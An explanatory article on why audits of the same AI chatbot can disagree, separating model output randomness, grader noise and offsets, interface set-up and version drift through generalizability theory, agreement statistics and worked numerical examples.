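# Separating auditor disagreement from model randomness in audits of AI systems

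## Why two audits of the same AI system can disagree

Two competent auditors can test the same AI system and publish different findings. An AI audit tests a system against a standard, such as a law, a company's published policy or a list of harmful behaviours. The auditor, who may be a person or an organisation, runs the test and chooses which prompts to send, which interface, settings and tools to use, and who scores the answers. These choices are part of the test. The scorer, or grader, may be a person or another AI model (a model grader).

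Suppose two auditors each ask the same chatbot once to reproduce a passage from a copyrighted book, and only the first reports a violation. The chatbot may have printed the passage for one and declined for the other, because it draws its answers partly at random. Or both auditors may have received similar answers, such as a summary with a few quoted lines, and their graders judged them differently. The auditors may also have set up their tests differently, one using the public website with web search and the other a program that queries the model directly. Or the company may have changed the chatbot between the two tests.

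Any one of the four causes could produce one violation and one clean result, and several may be at work together. The two reports aren't enough to tell which occurred, because the answer, grader, set-up and date all differ between them. The auditors could learn something about grading by having the graders swap answers, and could measure how much the answers vary by having one auditor send the prompt fifty more times that afternoon. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives each such source its own variance component, the part of the total variance in scores that comes from that source. The remedy depends on which component is large. For example, adding test questions does not reduce disagreement between graders.

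People often use "auditor disagreement" to mean every cause of conflicting audit results except the model's randomness. The term covers both differences in grading and differences in set-up, which auditors have to reduce in different ways.

### How one prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The conversion uses a setting called temperature. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

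*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between token scores, which makes the highest-scoring token more likely to be chosen, and raising it has the opposite effect. If a reply can open only with "Sorry" or "Sure", and "Sorry" scores one point higher, the reply opens with "Sorry" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and about 97% at 0.3. At temperature 0, by convention, the software always takes the highest-scoring token. The earliest random choices matter most because every later token depends on them, and a reply that opens with "Sure" will probably go on to comply.

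Output variance is the variation among outputs from an unchanged system given the same prompt and settings. It can affect the decisions that auditors care about. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models 20 times each, using five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws) at each of four temperatures. A model grader then labeled the responses. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, the label changed between seeds on 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 23.6% at temperature 1, though some of those changes came from the grader.

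How often two auditors disagree by chance alone depends on which answers count as violations under the standard. One of Larsen's prompts, a request for a copyrighted passage, drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones. If two auditors each picked one of those 20 answers at random, they would reach opposite verdicts about a quarter of the time if only full answers counted as violations, and about half the time if partial answers counted too. The 20 answers span all four temperatures, so their spread reflects somewhat more than the model's randomness at a single setting.

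Auditors cannot always turn the temperature down. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature and the two related sampling settings, and some values produce an error. An auditor of such a model has to measure the output variance by repeating prompts, because no setting will suppress it.

### Three ways for graders to differ

A grader uses a rubric to give each output a label or a number, and the auditor combines these into a rate or an average. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two versions of ChatGPT. Another model played a user drifting into delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Two research assistants marked each reply for eight behaviours, including pushback, flattery and harmful advice, and rated each instance from 1 to 3. GPT-5 graded the same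 replies.

A grader who scores the same output twice may give it different scores, and this variation is called repeat noise. Model graders have repeat noise because they sample their text, which also causes output variance in chatbots. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had the model Qwen 3 compare the same pairs of conversations three times under unchanged settings. It picked the same winner all three times in 61.3% of cases.

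A grader offset is a persistent tendency to score more strictly or leniently than other graders. If one grader gives three outputs 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, they rank the outputs identically, but their scores differ by one point each time. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that an offset makes claims about the level of a score less reliable but does not affect claims about ranking. Most compliance audits assess level. With a pass mark of 3.5, the first grader passes one output and the second passes two.

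If the second grader instead gives 4, 3 and 2, the averages match, so there is no offset, but the graders rank the first and last outputs in opposite order. Grader-by-output disagreement is the disagreement about particular outputs that remains after removing the offsets and the repeat noise. An audit that publishes only averages will hide it.

This last kind of disagreement need not be anyone's mistake. Kirgis and colleagues looked at replies where one assistant had marked a behaviour and the other had not, and found that the second had often marked overlapping text under a different label. The most common swap was "delusion reinforcement" in place of "escalation" or "harmful advice", which suggests that the rubric's categories overlap. In the copyright case, the graders may disagree about the standard itself. One holds that a few quoted lines break the rule, the other that they are fair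 use, and each would give the same verdict if asked again. More grading would measure this disagreement precisely, but resolving it requires a decision about what the standard means.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of outputs to which two graders give the same label. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the other, as "safe" usually is in a safety audit. Suppose 95% of outputs are safe, and two graders each label 95% of outputs "safe" at random, without reading them. Both choose "safe" for 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of outputs and "unsafe" for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%. Haldar and Hockenmaier use this arithmetic to show that 90% agreement can be worse than chance.

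Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement that chance would produce given how often each grader uses each label,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below chance. In the example, 90% agreement gives a kappa of about −0.05, and even 95% agreement gives only 0.47. This low value is fair because each grader labels 50 of 1,000 outputs unsafe, and at 95% agreement they have only 25 of those in common, so each grader labels safe half of the outputs the other labels unsafe.

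Larsen's two model graders agreed on 89.1% of labels, with a kappa of 0.62, which implies that they would have agreed on about 71% by chance. For the human graders in the ChatGPT audit, kappa was 0.415 over all eight behaviours, but it ranged from 0.128 for harmful advice to 0.730 for referring the user to outside help. Deciding whether advice is harmful takes more judgement than recognising a suggestion to call a crisis line. An audit whose main finding concerned harmful advice would therefore rest on labels for which two people agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. Merging the eight behaviours into "positive" and "negative" raised kappa to 0.500, as one would expect if graders sometimes chose different behaviours within the same group.

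Kappa in its basic form handles two graders and unordered labels. Krippendorff's alpha is more general. It compares the observed disagreement *D*ₒ with the disagreement *D*ₑ expected by chance:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

With Krippendorff's alpha, the auditor chooses how much each kind of disagreement counts. On a five-point scale, for example, a 1 against a 2 can count less than a 1 against a 5. Alpha also works with any number of graders and with missing scores, so it suits audits where nobody has time to grade everything. Haldar and Hockenmaier also apply it to repeated runs of one grader, to measure how much that grader's scores vary from run to run.

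Neither coefficient identifies the cause of a low value, since noise, offsets and disputes over particular outputs can all lower it. Separating these causes requires repeated grading, preferably in a crossed design, where every grader scores every output. A high value does not show that the graders are right, because two graders with the same bias will agree with each other and both be wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of model graders that favour whichever of two answers comes first.

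### The developer interface and the product

A set-up difference is a difference between audits in interface, settings, tools, simulated users or test environment. Differences in interface are easy to overlook. Most researchers reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to a named model and receive text back. The public mostly uses a product built on the model, such as the ChatGPT website. The product may add a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), web search, memory of earlier chats and safety filters, and it may route some requests to a different model. Anthropic's *System prompts* page states that updates to the system prompt in its Claude apps do not apply to the API. Anthropic publishes one version of this prompt, used in some chats with web search off, and does not publish others.

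Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts from nine benchmarks to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the chatbot interface. They sent the two copies of each prompt within seconds of each other, repeated everything five times and scored all the answers the same way. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and repeated runs agreed slightly more often there (96.9% against 94.8%).

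Some gaps are much larger than the average. On a test of whether a model sides with users regardless of what they have done, in which a higher score means less flattery, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% through the API and 44.2% in the app. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking did better than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API but worse on the website, so two careful auditors using different channels would have disagreed about which model was less biased.

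When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated approximations of the product's system prompts to the API, the average size of the gap fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the sampling settings had no significant effect on accuracy. Some of the gap may come from the model itself, because outsiders cannot confirm that the website and the API run the same version of it. The same caution applies to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI shopping advice. Its ChatGPT answers relied on editorial and review sites in the consumer interface and on manufacturers' and brands' sites through the API, but the two conditions also differed in model configuration.

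Both the size and the direction of the gap between API and website results can change from one model to the next. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as on the website, while ChatGPT-5 showed slightly more on the website. An auditor therefore cannot use a standard correction to convert API results into product results.

Two audits can differ in set-up even when they use the same channel. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Claude Fable 5.2 to high, so an auditor who moves an old script to the newer model without setting the effort level also changes how much the model thinks before it answers. Anthropic also lets developers redirect requests to an older model when Fable 5.2's safety filters decline them. If one auditor turns this option on and another leaves it off, the first will record answers from the older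 model where the second records refusals.

### A system that changes under one name

Version drift is change over time in the behaviour of a system sold under one name, whether or not the company announces it. A hidden provider change is one the company makes to the model, serving software, routing or system prompt without telling the auditor. It can cause drift, and it can also make two tests on the same day differ if the company sends some users to a new version first.

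Kirgis and colleagues compared their API tests of ChatGPT-5 from early October 2025 with mid-August results from an earlier benchmark, SpiralBench, which used the same 14 opening prompts. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, but in October positive behaviour outweighed negative by a similar factor. GPT-5 graded both sets, so a switch from human to model grading cannot explain the reversal. A general difference between the two test procedures is also an unlikely explanation, because ChatGPT-4o scored about the same on both dates. The best explanation is that the model offered under the name ChatGPT-5 changed between the tests, although confirming this would require OpenAI's records.

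A model grader accessed through an API can also drift, which would look like a change in the system under test. An auditor who plans several rounds of data collection can check for this by keeping an anchor set of stored outputs that the graders score again in each round. Because the stored outputs stay the same, the grading has changed if their scores shift by more than the normal variation between repeated gradings.

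## The measurement model and which comparisons identify each source

Generalizability theory is a branch of measurement statistics that splits the error in a score into parts with different causes. It comes from educational testing, where two readers may mark the same essay differently and a student may do well on one question and badly on the next. Older test theory treats a score as a true score plus one error term. Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam replaced that term with several in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). In the teaching module *Generalizability Theory* (1992), Brennan calls their book authoritative but too hard for most beginners, and describes Shavelson and Webb's 1991 primer as a fairly simple treatment of most of the important issues. Brennan's longer book of the same name (2001) is the standard modern textbook.

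The theory concerns how well a score obtained under one set of conditions represents the scores that other acceptable conditions would have produced. The investigator decides which conditions are acceptable. In Brennan's module, one investigator accepts only college instructors with a doctorate in English as essay raters, while another is interested in high school teachers. Auditors make the same choice when they decide who may grade. If one auditor wants copyright lawyers and another accepts any careful reader, they cannot settle their disagreement by estimating variance.

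### A score as a sum of effects

Suppose an auditor sends several prompts to a chatbot, collects several outputs for each prompt, and has several graders score every output more than once. Each score is then a sum of seven terms:

*X* = μ + *P* + *O* + *G* + *PG* + *OG* + *E*

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | The average over all acceptable prompts, outputs and graders |
| *P* | The difference between this prompt's average and μ |
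| *O* | The difference between this output and the average for its prompt |
| *G* | The grader's offset |
| *PG* | The grader's extra strictness or leniency on this prompt |
| *OG* | The grader's extra strictness or leniency on this output |
| *E* | Repeat noise |

*PG* and *OG* together make up grader-by-output disagreement. A grader who counts any quoted song lyric as a violation will be strict on every output from a prompt about lyrics, which is a *PG* effect. A grader who takes one sarcastic answer literally, and would read it the same way again, produces an *OG* effect.

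The model assumes that the effects are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

σ²(*X*) = σ²(*P*) + σ²(*O*) + σ²(*G*) + σ²(*PG*) + σ²(*OG*) + σ²(*E*)

The six terms on the right are the variance components, and σ²(*O*) is the output variance. The equation describes one system under one set-up on one date. An auditor who varies the set-up or the date can add terms for that factor and its interactions. If the auditor holds them constant, their effects are part of μ and the auditor cannot estimate them separately.

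In education, the variance between students is the signal and the rest is error. An audit of a single chatbot has no such signal, because it estimates μ and all six components make that estimate less certain. If an audit compares several chatbots, each gets its own term and the variance between them becomes the signal. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studies how large a benchmark must be when models grade it, sets up its equation this way.

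### Crossed or nested, random or fixed

Two factors are crossed if every level of one occurs with every level of the other, as when every grader scores every output. Outputs are nested within prompts because each output answers only one prompt. Graders can be nested too. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education, gives an example from the TOEFL English test, in which different raters scored each examinee's answer to each writing task. A fully crossed design with examinees, tasks and raters has seven components, but the TOEFL design has only four because the raters' offsets and all their interactions merge into one.

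A factor is random if its levels stand for a larger pool, and fixed if a repeat of the study would use the same levels again. The choice changes the results even when the data stay the same. In Brennan's module, a hypothetical writing test has three essay questions and two raters. The test's generalizability coefficient is the share of variance in students' average scores that reflects real differences between them when only their ranking matters. It is 0.74 if the questions are random and 0.88 if they are fixed, but the higher figure applies only to those three questions. Huebner, Skar and Huang point out in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* that at least one factor has to be random, because the error would be zero by definition if every factor were fixed.

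If a regulator gives every auditor the same 200 prompts, the prompts are fixed, so differences between prompts cannot explain why two auditors report different rates. If each auditor writes its own prompts, the prompts are random and σ²(*P*) adds to the expected gap between the auditors' rates.

Model graders can be treated as a sample of capable models or as a fixed panel. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated a study in which three models graded 120 written requests by language learners, using four wordings of the same rubric and five runs of each combination. The generalizability coefficient for one run of all 12 combinations was 0.93 when the three models represented any capable model and 0.98 when they were fixed, but the fixed-panel scores described only what those three models would decide. An audit that uses one company's model as its grader supports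 a similarly narrow conclusion, unless the standard itself names that model.

### Estimating the components

The classical estimates come from mean squares, each of which is a sum of squared deviations divided by the number of deviations that are free to vary. Suppose one prompt has *n*ₒ outputs, and each of *n*g graders scores every output *n*ᵣ times. With only one prompt, *PG* merges into *G*, which leaves four components and four mean squares.

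| Mean square | Variation it measures | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| MS(*O*) | Between the outputs' averages | σ²(*E*) + *n*ᵣσ²(*OG*) + *n*g*n*ᵣσ²(*O*) |
| MS(*G*) | Between the graders' averages | σ²(*E*) + *n*ᵣσ²(*OG*) + *n*ₒ*n*ᵣσ²(*G*) |
| MS(*OG*) | Left over in each grader's average for each output | σ²(*E*) + *n*ᵣσ²(*OG*) |
| MS(*E*) | Between repeated scores by one grader for one output | σ²(*E*) |

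The auditor sets each observed mean square equal to its expected value and solves from the bottom row upwards. MS(*E*) estimates the repeat noise directly. The other estimates are

σ²(*OG*) = [MS(*OG*) − MS(*E*)] / *n*ᵣ

σ²(*G*) = [MS(*G*) − MS(*OG*)] / (*n*ₒ*n*ᵣ)

σ²(*O*) = [MS(*O*) − MS(*OG*)] / (*n*g*n*ᵣ)

In the example where one grader scored three outputs 2, 3 and 4 and the other scored them 3, 4 and 5, MS(*O*) is 2, MS(*G*) is 1.5 and MS(*OG*) is 0. The estimated variance is therefore 1 for outputs, 0.5 for grader offsets and 0 for everything else.

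If the second grader gives 4, 3 and 2 instead, MS(*O*) and MS(*G*) are both 0 and MS(*OG*) is 2. All the variation now comes from disagreement over particular outputs and repeat noise, which cannot be separated because each grader scored each output only once. The formula gives −1 for the variance between outputs, which is impossible for a variance. NCME attributes negative estimates to sampling variability, which a larger sample may reduce, and notes that analysts often set them to zero. Three outputs and two graders are far too few for a real estimate.

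A pilot with two or three graders can measure run-to-run variation well but reveal little about how much graders in general differ in strictness, even if it collects many scores. Kishore's simulation produced 7,200 scores from only three grader models. The estimated variance of the models' offsets was 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136, while the interval for run-to-run variation was only 0.104 to 0.112.

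Most analysts now fit the same equation as a mixed model, a regression with random effects, which handles missing scores better. Kishore got the same components from both methods to three decimal places, and deleting 3% of the scores at random changed no component by more than 0.001.

### Drawing again and grading again

Manufacturers check their measuring instruments with a similar analysis, called a gauge repeatability and reproducibility study, in which several operators each measure the same parts several times. Repeatability is the variation when one operator measures the same part again, and reproducibility is the variation between operators. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) adapts this approach to panels of model graders.

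In an audit, the part is a stored output and the operator is a grader. An auditor cannot reproduce a particular chatbot output on demand, because sending the prompt again draws a new one. But any number of graders can score a stored output, even months later. Grading the same output again varies only the grading, while drawing a new output and grading it varies both. An auditor can estimate output variance from the difference between these two variances.

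The table shows what five common designs can separate when the system, set-up and date stay the same and each prompt has several outputs.

| Design | Separates | Leaves merged |
|---|---|---|
| One grader scores each output once | Prompts from outputs | Output variance, disagreement and repeat noise |
| Each grader scores one output that nobody else scores | Nothing | Everything |
| One grader scores each output several times | Repeat noise | Output variance and the grader's lasting quirks |
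| Every grader scores every output once | Prompts, outputs and offsets | Disagreement over single outputs and repeat noise |
| Every grader scores every output several times | All six components | Nothing in the equation |

With only one grader, a respectable reliability coefficient may have little to do with the grader. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdict for every item was known. KR-20, a common reliability coefficient, was 0.5223 on the model's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct ones, so a grader that never erred would have scored almost the same. In simulation, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68, with the grader's error rate held at 4.72%.

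If two graders score different outputs and reach opposite verdicts, the cause could be any term in the equation. More data helps if the auditors pool their outputs and assign them to graders at random, because the graders' offsets can then be estimated from their average scores. If each auditor grades only the outputs it collected, differences in set-up and date also affect those averages.

Repeating the grading with one grader measures repeat noise but can't separate the grader's consistent habits from properties of the output. In Kishore's simulation, repeated runs of a single model with a single rubric wording agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.91 and 0.94). But the generalizability coefficient for one such score was only 0.74, because other models and wordings would have ranked the responses differently.

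When every grader scores every output only once, *OG* and *E* can't be estimated separately. *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs per grader for this reason. The distinction affects what the auditor should do next, because having the same graders score again averages out only *E*, the repeat noise.

Repeating identical requests also helps auditors avoid mistaking noise for a change in the grader. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) sent identical ranking requests to model graders. Agreement between one day and the next was 0.78, below the 0.99 they had required. This does not show that the grader had changed overnight, because in a follow-up, agreement was 0.805 for repeats on the same day and 0.800 for repeats on different days. Nearly all the disagreement was therefore present within a single day.

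Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this general difficulty "the problem of one." If a study has only one level of a factor, such as one grader or one set-up, the factor's effects can't be separated from other effects. Neither collecting more data of the same kind nor averaging repeated studies that each use a different single level solves this. A small side study with two levels of the factor can help, even if it covers only some of the outputs.

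When a fixed and a random factor have merged and a side study is impossible, Brennan suggests analysing the data twice, treating the merged factor first as random and then as fixed. In a hypothetical essay test scored by one automated system, the two analyses gave coefficients of 0.60 and 0.81, and the correct value was 0.69. An auditor in this position can report the two coefficients as a range.

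### A yes/no example

Many audits record only whether an output breaks a rule. Suppose 30% of a chatbot's outputs for one prompt break the rule, and each grader mislabels any output with probability 10%, independently of the other graders. A grader will flag 90% of the violations and 10% of the other outputs, which is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of all outputs.

Two graders who label the same output disagree when exactly one of them errs, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. If two auditors each run the prompt once and each has one grader label the resulting output, they reach opposite verdicts with probability 2 × 0.34 × 0.66 = 44.9%.

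These two rates are enough to split the variance. If two independent yes/no labels have the same probability of "yes", the chance that they differ is twice the variance of each. The total variance is therefore half of 44.88%, or 0.2244, and the grading part is half of 18%, or 0.09. The remaining 0.1344 comes from the outputs.

The expected label is 0.9 for a violation and 0.1 for any other output, so the output part of the variance is 0.8² × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.1344. With perfect graders it would be 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Grading errors shrink the measured difference between violations and other outputs. They also raise the reported rate from 30% to 34%, a bias that cannot be detected from the variance split.

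The 0.09 variance could come from repeat noise or from lasting disagreement between graders. To find out, the auditor asks one grader to label the same outputs again. The grader will contradict its first labels on 18% of outputs if its errors are fresh each time, and on none if they are permanent. If it contradicts itself on 6%, then 0.03 of the variance comes from repeat noise and the other 0.06 from lasting differences between graders.

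These results assume that the graders make errors independently. Suppose instead that some outputs tend to mislead both graders, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Each grader still errs 10% of the time, but they now disagree on only 9% of shared outputs. The rate for separately drawn outputs remains 44.9%. The same calculation now gives 0.045 for grading and 0.1794 for outputs, even though the chatbot and each grader's error rate are unchanged.

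If both graders make exactly the same errors, they never disagree on a shared output, and the calculation assigns the whole 0.2244 to the outputs. Their labels look like those of two perfect graders examining a chatbot with a true violation rate of 34%. Regrading by the same two graders can't distinguish the two cases, so the auditor needs outputs whose correct labels are known, or a grader who doesn't share the errors.

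Model graders may well share errors, since they often learn from overlapping text and similar human preferences. Ba and colleagues tested a panel of 17 graders on about 28,000 items built from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the panel's majority vote was wrong 23% of the time. If the graders were equally accurate and erred independently, each would have to be wrong about 41% of the time to produce that result, not much better than guessing between two options. Shared errors are a more plausible explanation, although the panel may also have included some very weak graders.

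Kishore built a shared error into the simulation by making all three models reward longer responses. A response one standard deviation longer than average gained 0.23 points relative to the human scores. This length effect accounted for part of the variance that appeared to be signal, but neither the reliability coefficients nor the usual measures of agreement with human raters revealed it. It showed up only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with the length of each response.

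### From a pilot to a design

Generalizability theory calls the pilot that estimates the components a G study, for generalizability, and the planning step that uses them a D study, for decision. In a 1965 paper on tests with two sources of error, Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam had already proposed using estimated components to design an efficient procedure.

The planning rule is to divide each component by the number of separate levels over which the final result averages. For an audit with *n*ₚ prompts, *n*ₒ outputs per prompt, *n*g graders who score everything and *n*ᵣ repeats, the variance of the average score is

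σ²(*P*)/*n*ₚ + σ²(*O*)/(*n*ₚ*n*ₒ) + σ²(*G*)/*n*g + σ²(*PG*)/(*n*ₚ*n*g) + σ²(*OG*)/(*n*ₚ*n*ₒ*n*g) + σ²(*E*)/(*n*ₚ*n*ₒ*n*g*n*ᵣ)

The formula treats prompts as random. If they are fixed, the σ²(*P*) term drops out. Repeated grading reduces only the last term. Only adding graders reduces the uncertainty from the grader offset. If the violation rates that graders report vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, an audit with one grader has that much uncertainty from the choice of grader, however many outputs it collects.

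A school science assessment shows how the planning step can reduce the number of ratings needed. In *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment*, Brennan reports a variance of 0.493 for the interaction between students and tasks, meaning that different students did well on different tasks, and only 0.003 for differences in rater strictness. Using ten tasks with one rater instead of five tasks with three raters reduces the ratings per student from 15 to 10 and raises the generalizability coefficient from 0.73 to 0.82.

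The balance can be very different with model graders. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analysed 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between three model graders made up 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements over particular items made up another 16.7%. Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. Adding graders would reduce the error most in that case. Using the science assessment's one-rater plan there would be a serious mistake, so auditors have good reason to run a pilot on their own task.

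In Kishore's simulation, scoring each response five times with one model and one rubric wording raised the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78. Using four scores, from two models with two wordings each, raised it from 0.74 to 0.88 at a lower cost. The coefficient for a single score was only 0.67 when the level of the score mattered as well as the ranking, as it does in a compliance audit.

The yes/no example shows a conflict between precision and diagnosis. Suppose the auditor can collect 100 labels, and the graders' errors are independent from one label to the next.

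| Outputs | Labels per output | Standard error of the violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.7 points |
| 50 | 2 | 6.0 points |
| 10 | 10 | 12.0 points |

Labelling each output once gives the most precise rate, but it mixes output variance with grading noise. The auditor can keep most of that precision by labelling many outputs once and regrading a random subset to estimate how much of the variance comes from grading.

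### Exchanging outputs between auditors

Two auditors who have finished their work can still learn why their results differ if they stored the model outputs they collected. Suppose auditor A found violations in 12% of its outputs and auditor B found them in 20% of its outputs. They then grade each other's outputs, ideally without knowing which auditor collected each one. B flags 17% of A's outputs, and A flags 15% of B's.

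| | A's outputs | B's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A grades | 12% | 15% |
| B grades | 17% | 20% |

B's grader gives a rate five points higher than A's on either set of outputs, and B's outputs score three points higher than A's with either grader. The difference between graders therefore accounts for five points of the eight-point gap, and the difference between outputs accounts for the other three.

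The gap between graders will rarely be the same on both sets of outputs. If A had flagged 18% of B's outputs, the gap would be five points on A's outputs and two on B's. Averaging the two would attribute 3.5 of the eight points to the graders and 4.5 to the outputs. But the unequal gaps would suggest that the graders disagree about something more common in one set than in the other, and the auditors should look at those outputs before relying on the averages.

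The two parts also differ in precision. Suppose each auditor collected 200 outputs, each for a different prompt. On A's outputs, B might flag 14 that A passed and pass 4 that A flagged. The five-point gap between graders would then have a standard error of about 2.1 points, because both graded the same outputs. The three-point gap between A's and B's outputs, with A grading both, has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so chance alone could easily produce it. With about 1,000 outputs each, that standard error would fall to 1.5 points.

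The part of the gap that follows the outputs includes the effects of every difference in how and when the auditors collected them, such as different prompts, a different interface or a new version of the model. So even a gap too large for chance would not show that the chatbot had changed. Swapping outputs cannot separate these effects, because the stored texts contain all of them. The auditors would have to collect new outputs, for instance by running both set-ups on the same day with the same prompts. If the gap persisted, a difference in date could not explain it.

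The same grid works for one auditor who tests a system on two dates and replaces the model grader in between. The columns are the outputs from each date, and the rows are the old and new versions of the grader. With the same four percentages, the new grader accounts for five points of the apparent rise, and the change in outputs accounts for three. Those three points may reflect chance, a change in the auditor's set-up or a change in the system.

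This calculation needs both the old outputs and the old grader, which its provider may have withdrawn. The auditor can still have the new grader grade the old outputs, which is the purpose of an anchor set. That fills three of the four cells (12%, 17% and 20%). The auditor can still calculate the five-point and three-point parts, but can't check without the fourth cell whether the old grader's results would have shown the same three-point rise.

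## Experiments that grade the same outputs again

In a regrading experiment, the auditor stores a set of outputs and has graders score them more than once. Nobody runs the chatbot again, so any change in the scores comes from the grading.

Model graders can change over time, so their repeat gradings should run close together. Human graders remember what they have read, so they should grade the outputs again after a delay, in a different order and without seeing their earlier scores.

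### Model graders that contradict themselves

Haldar and Hockenmaier had three models each grade the same texts three times with the same prompt and settings. In one task, the grader decided whether a machine-written summary was factually consistent with its source article. In another, it read two chatbots' conversations with the same user and chose the better one or declared a tie. Krippendorff's alpha between the runs was as follows.

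| Grader | Factual consistency | Conversation comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

None of the graders reached 0.8, a common threshold for good agreement. Qwen 3 was the most consistent, giving the same verdict in all three runs for 61.3% of conversations. When three verdicts are not unanimous, at least two of the three pairs of runs conflict, so a pair of Qwen's runs disagreed on at least 25.8% of conversations on average.

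Consistency also depended on the criterion. When the graders rated summaries from 1 to 5, all three were unreliable on fluency, but DeepSeek and Qwen were much steadier on coherence. An auditor therefore can't assume that a grader's repeat noise on one criterion will be the same on another.

Some newer graders are more consistent. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), Gemma 4 31B scored the messages in a group discussion three times, and agreement between runs was very high. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Claude gave each short clinical summary the same score in all five runs.

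For the other models in the clinical study, measured agreement depended heavily on the choice of statistic. Their intraclass correlation (ICC), which is high when most of the variance in scores comes from real differences between texts, was at least 0.88. But Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels, was as low as 0.32. Fleiss' kappa treats a one-point difference as a complete disagreement, while the ICC barely penalises it. A high ICC therefore does not rule out changed verdicts when a one-point difference can turn a pass into a fail.

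### Switching sampling off

The obvious remedy for repeat noise is to set the grader's temperature to 0. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried this on the factual consistency task and compared the grader's labels with human labels using balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on consistent summaries and on inconsistent ones.

| Grader | Average single run | Majority vote of three runs | Sampling off |
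|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

They conclude that switching sampling off makes graders less accurate, which is a little strong because the drops of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the normal spread between runs. It is safer to conclude that switching it off removed the repeat noise without making the graders more accurate. Majority voting did improve accuracy, by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

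Taking a majority vote over repeated runs makes a grader's usual answer more likely to be the final one, whether or not it is right. If the grader labels a certain summary correctly 70% of the time, a majority of three runs will be correct 78% of the time. If it is correct only 30% of the time, voting lowers that to 22%.

At temperature 0, a grader may not give the verdict it gives most often under sampling. Many graders write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and an early choice of token can lead to a conclusion that is rare under sampling.

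A perfectly repeatable grader can still be wrong. A program that labels every output "safe", for example, has no repeat noise but misses every violation. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less obvious case. The researchers took 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people and made 55 versions of each, changing the wording, order or layout but keeping the itinerary. Three model graders then scored the plans at temperature 0.

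Gemini 3 Flash gave each unchanged plan the same score on all five repeats, but its scores for reworded versions of medium-quality plans for five people had a variance of 1.72, a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Regrading only the stored plans would have made Gemini look perfectly consistent. The other two graders' scores varied even on identical text, so temperature 0 does not guarantee repeatable scores.

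### Several models scoring the same texts

A crossed design with several graders can reveal habits that one grader repeats every time. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different providers score executives' answers to analysts in 1,946 earnings calls. The models scored each call on 13 measures, including sentiment, political risk and integrity. AI audits involve the same problem of scoring a fixed text.

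On average, differences between calls explained 34.4% of the variance in scores, and the models' offsets explained 33.4%. The remaining 32.2% combines disagreement over particular calls with repeat noise, because each model scored each call only once.

Individual measures varied widely around the averages. Differences between calls explained 74% of the variance for sentiment but only 13% for integrity. The models largely agreed on which executives sounded positive, but their integrity scores depended mostly on which model was grading.

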